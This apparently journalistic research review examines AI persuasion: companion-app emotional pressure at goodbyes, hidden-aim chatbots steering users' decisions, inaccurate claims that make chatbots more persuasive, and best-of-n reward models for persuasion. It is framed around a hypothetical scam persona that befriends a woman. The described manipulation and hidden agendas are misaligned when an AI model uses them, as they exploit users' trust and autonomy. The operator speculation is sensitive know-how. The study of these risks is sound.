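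The setting with the strongest effect may be quite different for a chatbot that poses as a human. Marta sees nothing odd in a 58-year-old woman talking about her mother, so Dee could probably be much warmer without putting her off. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Four weeks of friendly conversation had no measurable effect on people's wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after, and found no difference between users of friendly and cold versions. Friendly chats lifted people's mood slightly more than cold ones at the time, but that advantage shrank over the month. Participants who talked about personal matters had slightly worse emotional health afterwards than those who discussed policy. Because the personal group was no worse off than people who had only a single session, the researchers suspect that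 it missed out on a benefit rather than being directly harmed.

Longer-term observational evidence is less reassuring, though not very firm. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months and found that people who increased their use of social chatbots tended to become lonelier. The increase in loneliness appeared on a single question about emotional isolation but not on a broader measure of social connection, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory. People who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

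The trial suggests that pleasant company is enough to keep people going back to a chatbot, at least for a month, even when it doesn't improve their lives. A chatphishing operator may therefore be able to keep people talking without providing any such benefit.

### Repetition mattered more than memory

Marta's friendship with Dee seemed to owe a lot to Dee remembering her knee operation. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), an experiment at Google DeepMind, tested how much this kind of personal information adds. For 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days, 992 people asked a chatbot for advice about their relationships. Some participants got a chatbot that had no information about them. Others got one that had summaries of their earlier chats, or a profile drawn from a long survey about their life and personality.

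Participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session, rated it as more competent and useful, and became more willing to follow its advice. Closeness rose at about the same rate in all three groups, by roughly 0.6 points between the first day and the fifth, on a scale where the average was about 4.2. Neither kind of personal information added to it. By the end, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert.

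On the first day, both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the advice. The researchers suggest that a chatbot may seem presumptuous if it knows things about someone before building rapport. This can't explain the result for the memory group, whose chatbot had nothing to remember yet. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the personalised chatbots had different written instructions, which seems the more likely cause.

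Everyone in the study chatted for all five days, so there was no comparison group without daily contact. The analysis also left out about a tenth of those who started, mostly dropouts, who may have enjoyed the chats less. The finding that personal information made little difference is firmer than the finding that repetition caused the growth in closeness, because participants were assigned at random to get a personalised chatbot or not.

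Kirk and colleagues found much the same about memory. Their participants easily noticed whether the chatbot remembered them, but memory had no effect on how much they liked it. It moved their view of the chatbot from tool towards friend by only 3 points, compared with 14 for a friendly manner. Even without any memory, friendly chatbots seemed more personalised than cold ones, by 13 points. So a warm manner may produce much of the effect that people credit to a good memory. But participants expected a machine to forget things, and it would be harder to explain why a supposed human friend had forgotten about an operation.

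Closeness grew over five days in the DeepMind trial, while the sense of connection fell over four weeks in the UK trial. These results can both be right, because Kirk and colleagues first asked about connection at the end of the first week, after any early growth would have happened. If so, people grow closer to a chatbot within days, and the relationship then levels off or weakens, even as they become more reluctant to give it up. The difference could also come from the topics, since everyone in the shorter study discussed personal relationships.

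In DeepMind's study, the rate at which participants revealed personal details grew faster when the chatbot had a memory than when it had none, although participants didn't report having been any more open. This result was exploratory, but it would interest an operator, who collects such details whether or not they deepen the friendship.

### Pressure at the goodbye

The trials used chatbots that researchers built, whereas companies that run companion apps have a financial reason to keep people talking, since most earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) at Harvard Business School studied what these apps do when a user tries to leave. They found that many users say goodbye before closing the app. In three sets of chatbot conversations, between 11 and 23 percent included a goodbye,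 and the share rose above half in some of the longest ones.

The team tested six popular apps, including Replika, Chai and Character.ai, with 1,200 farewells. In 37 percent of cases, the app replied with a tactic that could delay the user's exit. Five of the six apps did this. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* lists six types of tactic: complaining that the user is leaving too soon, offering a reward such as a selfie, claiming that the chatbot would suffer, demanding to know where the user is going, ignoring the goodbye, and describing physically holding the user back.

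The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells". The app's replies were real, but the researchers had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the app and then say goodbye. The 37 percent figure therefore applies to very new users, and the apps might treat a user of six months differently. Outsiders also can't tell whether the companies asked for this behaviour. A model could have learned clingy replies to goodbyes from romantic fiction, or from training that rewarded longer chats.

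The researchers then tried the tactics on 3,300 US adults in controlled chats. After saying goodbye, people who received a manipulative reply stayed longer and wrote more than people who received a neutral one, with up to 14 times as much activity. They stayed mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and some replied to argue. The tactics also made people more likely to say they would quit the app or criticise it to others, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or controlling.

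These experiments measured a change in behaviour, which counts as persuasion in the broad sense, and guilt trips fit El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation. But the experiments reveal little about long relationships, because the tactics worked after only about five minutes of contact and needed only ordinary politeness and curiosity. The anger is a reason for an operator with a six-week plan to avoid the cruder tactics, since a target who feels pressured may leave before being asked for money.

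### Whether attachment makes people easier to persuade

Barnes's argument about companion bots depends on attachment making people easier to persuade, an effect many researchers expect. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that companions could be more persuasive than ordinary chatbots because their users are attached to them and have told them intimate things. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the AI Security Institute's research, Gausen suggested that a system might use rapport to persuade people more effectively, but the relationship findings she then presented were about attachment and wellbeing.

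The closest thing to a test, *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), lasted a single session. The researchers told 407 people about a fictional city facing flooding and a budget that experts had recommended to manage the risks of a new flood barrier. Participants approved or rejected the budget, talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and then decided again. The assistant made the same arguments to everyone, but for some participants it was warm, praising their questions and adding emojis, and for some it based its explanations on their job or hobbies.

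The assistant with neither warmth nor tailoring was the most persuasive. Adding either one made it less persuasive, and adding both made it about as persuasive as the plain version. People who trusted the assistant more were also more persuaded, but neither warmth nor tailoring increased persuasion through trust. In every version, most people who had first approved the budget later rejected it.

This counts against the idea that a friendly tone is persuasive by itself. But it is weak evidence about bonds, because a few emojis from a stranger don't create one, and many people find emojis irritating in a conversation about flood defences.

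A chatbot could also earn trust by being right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor. In most of the experiments, the advisor was a language model that argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned it. In the first four conversations, the advisor was either always right, right half the time, or always wrong. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much participants still trusted it.

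When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they adopted the reliable assistant's answer 67 percent of the time and the always-wrong assistant's 21 percent. Without that feedback, the reliable assistant persuaded them 38 percent of the time and the always-wrong one 48 percent, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive. Feedback didn't fully protect people. The first experiment ended with a question that participants were unsure about, and an assistant that had already been wrong four times still persuaded 61 percent of them, compared with the roughly 40 percent who would have switched by chance.

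In these experiments, trust started high instead of building slowly, and it fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. If that is true more generally, an operator needs the weeks of contact more to keep people's trust in what the chatbot says than to create it. Marta will never get a set of correct answers to check the chatbot's claims about the hospital dispute against, and Jones and colleagues point out that political and personal questions often have none. Romance-baiting scammers go further and fake the feedback by allowing small early withdrawals, which make their advice look right.

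The five conversations took place in one sitting, and in the first experiment they averaged little more than a minute each, so the study is about a track record rather than affection. Of the tactics the advisors used, however, flattery had the strongest association with success. This is a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign some advisors to flatter, but it fits poorly with the result for the warm assistant in the flood experiment.

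Two longer studies tracked opinions for several weeks. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants' agreement with the AI during the conversations rose from 20.9 percent at the start to 28.5 percent four weeks later, with most of the increase by the second week. This is weak evidence that people become more receptive with practice, but everyone talked to the same kind of AI, so the study can't show that a bond was responsible. Participants may instead have learned that the AI was usually right.

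In the other study, *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with the same language model about the same topic: climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each conversation, they rated how much it had changed their opinion. The paper describes the data but doesn't report whether those ratings grew over the weeks. The data are public, so other researchers can check.

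A rise would be hard to interpret in any case, because the researchers had no comparison group and asked people to judge their own change of mind instead of measuring opinions before and after. They also told the models to point out fallacies and never let the user change the subject, which is a poor way to build rapport. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four conversations. Still, repeated contact could matter even if each chat persuades no better than the last, because a chatbot can make its case again as the effect of earlier chats fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), part of the effect of a single conversation had faded a month later.

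No published trial appears to have varied people's relationship with a chatbot over time and then reported a change in their political beliefs. Each existing study covers part of that.

| Study | Length of contact | What the researchers varied | Whether they measured persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | One session or four weeks | Friendliness, topic, memory | Yes, but they haven't published those results |
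| Akbulut and colleagues | Five days | Personal information | Only willingness to accept advice or suggestions |
| De Freitas and colleagues | One chat | Reply to a goodbye | Only time and messages after the goodbye |
| Yazan and colleagues | One chat | Warmth, tailoring | Yes, on a fictional budget |
| Jones and colleagues | Five chats in one sitting | Accuracy, feedback | Yes, on factual and reasoning questions |
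| Carrillo and colleagues | Four weekly chats | Model, topic | Yes, by self-report |

Kirk and colleagues have probably collected the missing data already. In policy discussions, the chatbot argued for a proposal, and participants rated their support for it before and after. Every week, participants also talked with the chatbot about a moral dilemma and about whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers plan to publish their analysis of influence separately. If the friendly versions are more persuasive from the first day, their manner is the likely cause, whereas an advantage that appears only after several weeks would suggest that the bond matters.

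The one change in belief the team has reported was about AI itself, nearly the same subject as Kokotajlo's invented 2020 example of slow persuasion. After four weeks, users of the friendly versions gave answers about 5 points closer to believing that AI is really conscious than users of the cold versions did. A single session had no detectable effect. But the friendly chatbots kept expressing feelings and describing experiences, which the cold ones didn't, and a month of reading such claims could have changed some users' minds without any attachment.

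## Chatbots that argue for a candidate or speak as a member of a party

A chatbot can shift political opinions a little in a few minutes, before any relationship has time to form. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues showed this in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Nature, 2025) by having chatbots campaign for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The chatbots were open about being software and trying to persuade, so the results indicate how persuasive argument can be without a disguise. Other experiments added some of what Dee relies on, such as a party identity or a hidden purpose.

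### Six minutes of campaigning

For the American experiment, the team recruited 2,306 people about two months before the 2024 presidential election. Participants rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a 100-point scale and explained it in writing. The researchers gave each explanation to a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates, chosen at random. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the researchers told the chatbot to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and to acknowledge the person's views. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot over about six minutes.

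The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, as Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. That is roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements that researchers tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters less, by 1.51 points according to Waldron and by more than two according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* gives 2.3 points, but swaps the two groups of voters. People who already supported the chatbot's candidate moved only slightly.

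The effects were much larger elsewhere. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots shifted the attitudes and voting intentions of opposition voters by about 10 points. In a smaller American experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, opinions moved by 10 to 14 points. The Massachusetts result makes it unlikely that Americans are just harder to persuade. A better explanation may be that most of them had been forming a view of Donald Trump for nine years but had thought very little about psychedelics.

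About a third of the effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary that Nature published alongside the study. If that share applies to likely Trump voters, their 3.9-point shift had shrunk to 1.3 points. Vargiu and Nai rightly point out that the shifts were therefore not just momentary, but most of the effect disappeared.

The American shifts also didn't change many votes. A voter whose support for Trump falls from 90 to 86 out of 100 still votes for Trump. Lisa Argyle, a political scientist who wasn't involved, told Science News that the chatbot changes "how warmly you feel" about the opposing candidate but not your view of your own candidate. A 10-point shift matters more because it can move a wavering voter past the middle of the scale.

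When the researchers barred the chatbot from using facts, it became far less persuasive, which fits other evidence that a chatbot's persuasiveness depends on how many factual claims it makes. The researchers checked the claims with an AI model validated against professional fact-checkers and found that most were accurate. But in all three countries, chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those that argued for left-leaning ones, even when told to stick to the facts. Politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed the difference. Gordon Pennycook, one of the senior researchers, compared it to the frequent finding that social media users on the right share more inaccurate information. Language models learn from what people write, so they may have fewer accurate arguments to draw on for one side.

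A campaign would also struggle to find an audience like the experiment's, whose participants had signed up to have a conversation. Ethan Porter, who studies political communication at George Washington University, said in comments quoted by Smithsonian magazine that outside an experiment it will be very hard to persuade people even to engage with such chatbots. Still, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns in the American midterm elections that experimented with AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. A chatbot that passes as a fellow member can get people to engage more easily. Marta read Dee's messages because she thought Dee was trying to save the hospital too.

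### Whether partisans ignore contrary facts

Porter thinks the election experiments count against the most pessimistic versions of the common belief that partisans reject facts that don't suit their side. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, he said that evidence can be "the bedrock of successful persuasion" even when it conflicts with what people already think. If partisans did simply reject such facts, a chatbot could gain little by arguing openly with the other side's voters, and posing as one of them might be the only approach worth trying.

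*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a stricter test. The researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers had told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making anything up.

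Among participants told nothing about the chatbot beforehand, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4. About a third gave it up entirely or switched to the economists' view. The chatbot persuaded both Democrats and Republicans. Some of the fall may not be due to the chatbot, because the researchers chose people who had just expressed a fairly strong opinion, and such people often give a milder answer when asked again. No group answered twice without a conversation, so the size of this effect is unknown.

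The comparison between groups doesn't have that problem. Before the chat, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party, and saw a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with one of that party's leading politicians. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, so the chatbot was 28 percent less persuasive. Only 22 percent of them gave up the belief. A more general notice that AI systems can be biased made no detectable difference, which suggests that people were reacting to the party involved and not just to the possibility of an unreliable chatbot.

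Participants who thought the chatbot favoured the other side wrote more than the others and argued harder, but on average they still changed their minds to some extent. So partisans seem to resist facts from a hostile source by arguing rather than by refusing to listen.

In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that framed their arguments in terms of political values. The chatbots shifted attitudes overall, but people with more extreme views sometimes seemed to hold them more firmly when a chatbot disagreed. The researchers based this last observation on reading the conversations and present it as a hypothesis for others to test.

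### Separating party from position

People who read the notice about ChatGPT's bias learned whose side it was on, but also what opinions to expect from it. Party and opinion are normally hard to separate. A Democrat who talks to a Republican about gun control expects to disagree, so if the conversation goes badly, the other person's party or their opinion could be the cause. Researchers could look for Republicans who agree with Democrats on guns, but such people are hard to find and match, and some will be friendlier or more patient than others. A chatbot can play any combination of party and opinion while keeping its manner much the same.

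In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) used chatbots to test the effects of party and agreement separately. In September 2025, they asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to choose a political issue and describe their position on it. Each participant then had a conversation of up to four exchanges with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned whether the chatbot spoke as a member of the participant's own party or the other one, and whether it agreed or disagreed with them. A Democrat who opposed tariffs might have talked to a Republican chatbot that also opposed them.

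The chatbot wasn't detectably more persuasive when it shared a participant's party. None of the four versions clearly made people's positions more moderate or more extreme, though the experiment could have missed a modest effect. In an analysis without the pilot participants, people whose own party's chatbot disagreed with them ended up 1.3 points closer to the middle of the scale than people whose own party's chatbot agreed with them. The margin of error extends to about 3 points, which is as large as the average shift in the American election experiment.

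On subjects other than the economy, which were more contentious, disagreement from their own party's chatbot moderated people's positions by 2.8 points, compared with 1.3 for the other party's. This was one of many comparisons between subgroups, and the 1.5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The chatbot's party more clearly affected how people felt about the two parties. The table compares each version with the chatbot that shared the participant's party and agreed with them.

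| Chatbot's party and opinion | Warmth towards own party (0–100) | Warmth towards other party (0–100) | Willingness to have such talks again (1–5) | Share who recognised its stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, agreed | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline | 97% |
| Own party, disagreed | −2.3 | No clear change | −0.2 | 54% |
| Other party, agreed | −1.0 | +4.3 | −0.6 | 81% |
| Other party, disagreed | No clear change | +2.3 | −0.8 | 63% |

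Before the conversations, people felt 47.5 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other, a gap researchers call affective polarisation. It shrank by 5.3 points when a chatbot from the other party agreed with the participant, because people warmed to that party. It shrank by 3.1 points when a chatbot from their own party disagreed, because they cooled towards their own side. Both experiences also made the two parties' positions on the issue seem closer together. Kim and colleagues argue that such surprises weaken the assumption that a person's party determines their opinions.

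The gap also shrank by 3.0 points when a chatbot from the other party disagreed. This effect disappeared when the researchers looked only at participants who had correctly recognised the chatbot's stance, so it may have come from the chatbot's politeness.

Talking with a polite opponent may well be enough to make people a little warmer toward the other party. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports that 500 people rated the other party 4.3 points higher after ten minutes with a chatbot that answered as a typical member of it. Their task was to learn how the other side thinks about environmental policy, and those whose understanding of its views improved most also tended to warm to it most.

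When Kim and colleagues surveyed 1,627 of their participants again at least four weeks later, the differences in warmth had gone. The only clear change left was that people whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still thought their views on the issue were 3.9 points further from their party's. An operator who can't change a voter's mind about an issue might therefore still make them feel further from their party, which could matter if the aim is to keep them from voting. This is speculative, because the experiment didn't measure turnout.

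The chatbot's party also seems to have affected whether people noticed that it disagreed with them. Disagreement was recognised by 54 percent of people whose chatbot belonged to their own party and 63 percent of those whose chatbot belonged to the other party. A difference that large would rarely occur by chance. The chatbots' civility probably hid some of the disagreement in both groups, but people seem to have been more inclined to think that a chatbot from their own party agreed with them. If so, Dee could express a view that Marta rejects without Marta realising that they disagree.

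People also said they were nearly as willing to discuss politics again after disagreeing with their own party's chatbot as after agreeing with it. Disagreeing with the other party's chatbot reduced their willingness much more. The question was about talking to members of the chatbot's party, so it doesn't directly measure whether people wanted to return to the chatbot. But the result suggests that a shared identity mostly helps a persona get more conversations, which a chatphishing operator needs in large numbers.

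However, when a chatbot speaking as a member of participants' own party disagreed with them, they thought it represented the party poorly, and their trust in AI fell. Dee avoids this by agreeing with Marta about the hospital. An operator who wants Marta's money can agree with her indefinitely, but one who wants her to change sides must eventually disagree with her.

The chatbot's party identity in this experiment was also weak. The instructions told participants which party it would represent, and everyone knew it was a machine, which cannot vote or belong to a local party branch. A Democrat may learn something about how Democrats think from such a chatbot without feeling any loyalty to it.

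### Friends and strangers

Evidence from real elections gives a better idea of what loyalty to a person can do, although it concerns turnout rather than opinions. *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) tested messages that Facebook showed its American users on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. One version encouraged people to vote and gave them a button to report that they had. Another added pictures of friends who had already pressed it. Public voting records showed that the plain message had no measurable effect on turnout, while people who saw their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw either the plain message or nothing.

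A personal message may raise turnout much more than a mass text. In *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout* (2021), Schein, Vafa and colleagues studied an app that helped its users text their friends about voting in the 2018 midterms. They estimated that a text from a friend raised turnout by about 8 percentage points, while mass texts from campaigns usually raise it by a point or less. The estimate for friends is less certain than one from a simple experiment, because users didn't always send the messages the app randomly assigned.

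This could be because people are more likely to open messages from friends, and because a friend may ask later whether they voted. Neither advantage depends on a better argument, so a survey experiment that pays everyone to read the same messages would not capture them. After five weeks of evening messages, Dee has both advantages too, and could ask Marta on polling day whether she had voted yet.

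But the Facebook experiment also gives a reason to doubt that an online persona would do as well as a real friend. The message affected recipients' friends, even those who hadn't seen it. Nearly all of this influence passed between close friends, who were more likely to know each other in person, and Marta has never met Dee. Getting a supporter to the polls is also easier than changing their mind, so a persona with Dee's advantages might be much better at mobilising people than at converting them.

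### When the slant is hidden

A chatbot can also influence people without declaring a side. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher, Feng and colleagues secretly gave some chatbots a liberal or conservative slant and left others neutral. About 300 Democrats and Republicans used the chatbots to help them form opinions on little-known policies and divide a city's budget between four public services. People moved toward their chatbot's slant, even when it went against their own party.

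Participants who recognised that the chatbot was biased were swayed about as much as those who didn't. People who knew more about AI were somewhat less affected, and Jillian Fisher suggested to Science News that knowing chatbots make mistakes might help people protect themselves.

Fisher and colleagues' result seems to conflict with that of DiGiuseppe and Robison, whose participants became harder to persuade once they read about ChatGPT's supposed bias. How people learned of the bias may explain the difference. DiGiuseppe and Robison chose at random whom to tell, and told them before the conversation began. Fisher and colleagues relied on people noticing for themselves, which usually happens partway through, after some of the arguments have had their effect. The people who noticed may also have had the most openly slanted conversations, which could have been more persuasive anyway. The result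 therefore shows that people who spot a bias can still be swayed by it, but it leaves open whether spotting it helps them resist.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied persuasion in everyday advice, where people have less reason to expect it than in politics. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o about practical matters such as loneliness, careers and money. In some conversations, the chatbot had a hidden aim that benefited its owner. In others, its hidden aim benefited the user, or it had none. Some versions also adapted their replies to a profile of the user. For example, a person might ask whether to start investing, and the chatbot might secretly try to get them to spend more. Before and after that conversation, the person would rate the statement that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk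 investments.

The researchers then ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasive quality on the conversations. None of the scores tracked how far people's beliefs had moved. A conversation might change someone's mind a lot with no obvious tricks, or contain many and have no effect. The commercial filters also failed on romance-baiting chats, but they didn't spot the conversations at all, whereas these methods can identify tactics but not their effect.

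One weakness of the comparison is that it ignored the direction of each shift and used only its size. A person who saw through the sales pitch and became more cautious about investing counted the same as one who fell for it. If tricks persuade some people and repel others, the comparison might miss a real connection. Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict the change in belief directly. The models' predictions correlated with the real changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, but some models consistently guessed too high and others too low.

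A chatbot's hidden aim may matter more than the particular tactics it uses. Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Sabour and colleagues, in which chatbots with hidden harmful aims pushed people towards worse financial and emotional decisions. Chatbots given only the aim did nearly as much damage as those also given explicit psychological tactics.

A chatbot can also slant its answers when no operator has told it to. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked ChatGPT the same election questions from their own accounts in the last days before the midterms, with and without its memory of earlier chats. With memory on, the answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party, mainly through what they emphasised. Two AI judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

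The lean was tiny, about a tenth of a standard deviation. The results are preliminary, and the audit didn't test whether the lean affected anyone's opinions. But the audit used real accounts during an election, and the chatbot was picking up some of its users' loyalties from their past conversations. An operator might need to give a chatbot very little information about Marta to make it sound like someone who shares her loyalties.

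### What months with a fellow member might add

In nearly all of these experiments, participants knew they were talking to an AI, and most conversations lasted ten minutes or less. Hiding that a chatbot is an AI may not make it much more persuasive by itself. Waldron describes another study by some of the same researchers, in which talking to a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, including among those who took it for a human expert. The arguments seem to have mattered more than who made them. But people listen to an expert for information. They may listen to a fellow party member partly out of loyalty, and the study didn't test the effect of loyalty.

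Time could change the result in either direction. In 1958, the psychologist Edwin Hollander proposed that people who go along with a group build up "idiosyncrasy credit", which lets them depart from its views later without losing their standing. If that applies to chatbots, the ones in Kim and colleagues' experiment had no credit because they disagreed from their first message. Dee would have built up credit for five weeks before saying anything that Marta might reject. But Marta would also have had five weeks to notice that nobody else in the campaign has ever met Dee.

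To find out, researchers would have to let a chatbot pass as a human member of someone's group, agree with them for weeks, and then argue for something they oppose. They could compare it with a chatbot that disagreed from the start and with one that said it was a machine. The experiment would be simple to design, but it would mean deceiving people about a friendship and about politics, and few ethics committees would be likely to approve it.

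## Chatbots compared with expert human persuaders

Researchers know much more about single conversations with chatbots than about long friendships with them. In a single conversation, a chatbot seems to persuade mainly by making many factual claims quickly, and this has let chatbots beat champion debaters. But Dee has to send short messages at a human pace, so a chatbot doing Dee's job would lose much of this advantage.

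### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study so far is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in Science in December 2025. In three experiments covering 707 political issues, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these participants with people who had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people by about 9 points, while reading a 200-word message by the same model moved them by 6.1.

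The researchers then looked for what made some conversations more persuasive than others. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, and a tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size but had different later training differed by 3.5 points.

Training a model specifically to persuade also helped. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that open-source models achieved without it. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. An operator can run such a model privately.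 It is harder to collect tens of thousands of conversations and measure how each one changes a person's opinion, but an operator who wants money could instead record which conversations end in a payment.

Kokotajlo had expected such data to help chatbots learn what works on particular people, but personalisation made little difference in this study. Giving the model information about the participant added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. The information covered each participant's initial opinion, their reasons for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. Dee knows far more about Marta, so the result doesn't settle how useful intimate knowledge is.

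The researchers also gave the chatbots one of eight sets of instructions. Chatbots told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told simply to be as persuasive as they could. Two psychological methods did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judging and exchanges personal experiences. Deep canvassing is the closest of the eight to what Dee does, but it may need a conversation longer than nine minutes, or a human persuader, to work well.

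More persuasive chatbots were often less accurate. Across all the experiments, 81 percent of the chatbots' claims were mostly accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, the share was 62 percent when the researchers told it to use facts and 78 percent when they gave it other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30 percent of them would be inaccurate.

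The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have helped. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, suggests that a model that keeps adding claims may eventually run out of reliable ones.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports experiments on immigration and the minimum wage with 19,145 participants and seven models released in 2025. The chatbots were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. On immigration, they raised support for their position by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a short video. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive overall and xAI's Grok 4 the least. Instructing the models to use facts made Claude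 and Grok somewhat more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 points to 11.0.

The three researchers had another AI model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with changes of opinion, while urging people to act, for example by calling a representative, had the strongest. This doesn't show that calls to action persuade, because a chatbot may wait to make them until the user has started to agree. The result is still some evidence against the idea that citing facts always persuades people.

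### The contest with debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether skilled humans can persuade better than chatbots, which the *Levers* experiments didn't test. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policies over text for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

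The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies they expected to argue best, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for a top prize of £1,000 and a bonus for each conversation. The researchers also ran a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people to find the most persuasive among them, and hired canvassers from a fundraising firm at £140 an hour.

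| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | Lead of the chatbots (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the policies | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | Research and some practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | Two further four-hour sessions | 9.7 | 4.1 |

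Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to a chatbot, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the various groups of human persuaders. The researchers also looked for individual persuaders who could match the chatbots. In the first two experiments, a few had higher raw scores than the chatbots, but fewer than chance alone would produce.

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back and used a tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the chatbot would have written instead at any point. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but gained only about 1 point, which could easily be chance.

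A chatbot's reply averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater's averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the chatbots to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the chatbots' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

The rules may have made the human persuaders slower than they would be in real campaigns. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep them from using AI, and the persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a folder of prepared answers would at least be faster. The contest was also limited to text, so the canvassers couldn't use their voice or presence.

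### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the chatbots won because writing quickly and at length let them fit more claims into a conversation. The unrestricted chatbots made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed ones made about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with chatbots, differences in the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89 percent of the variation between groups in how far opinions shifted.

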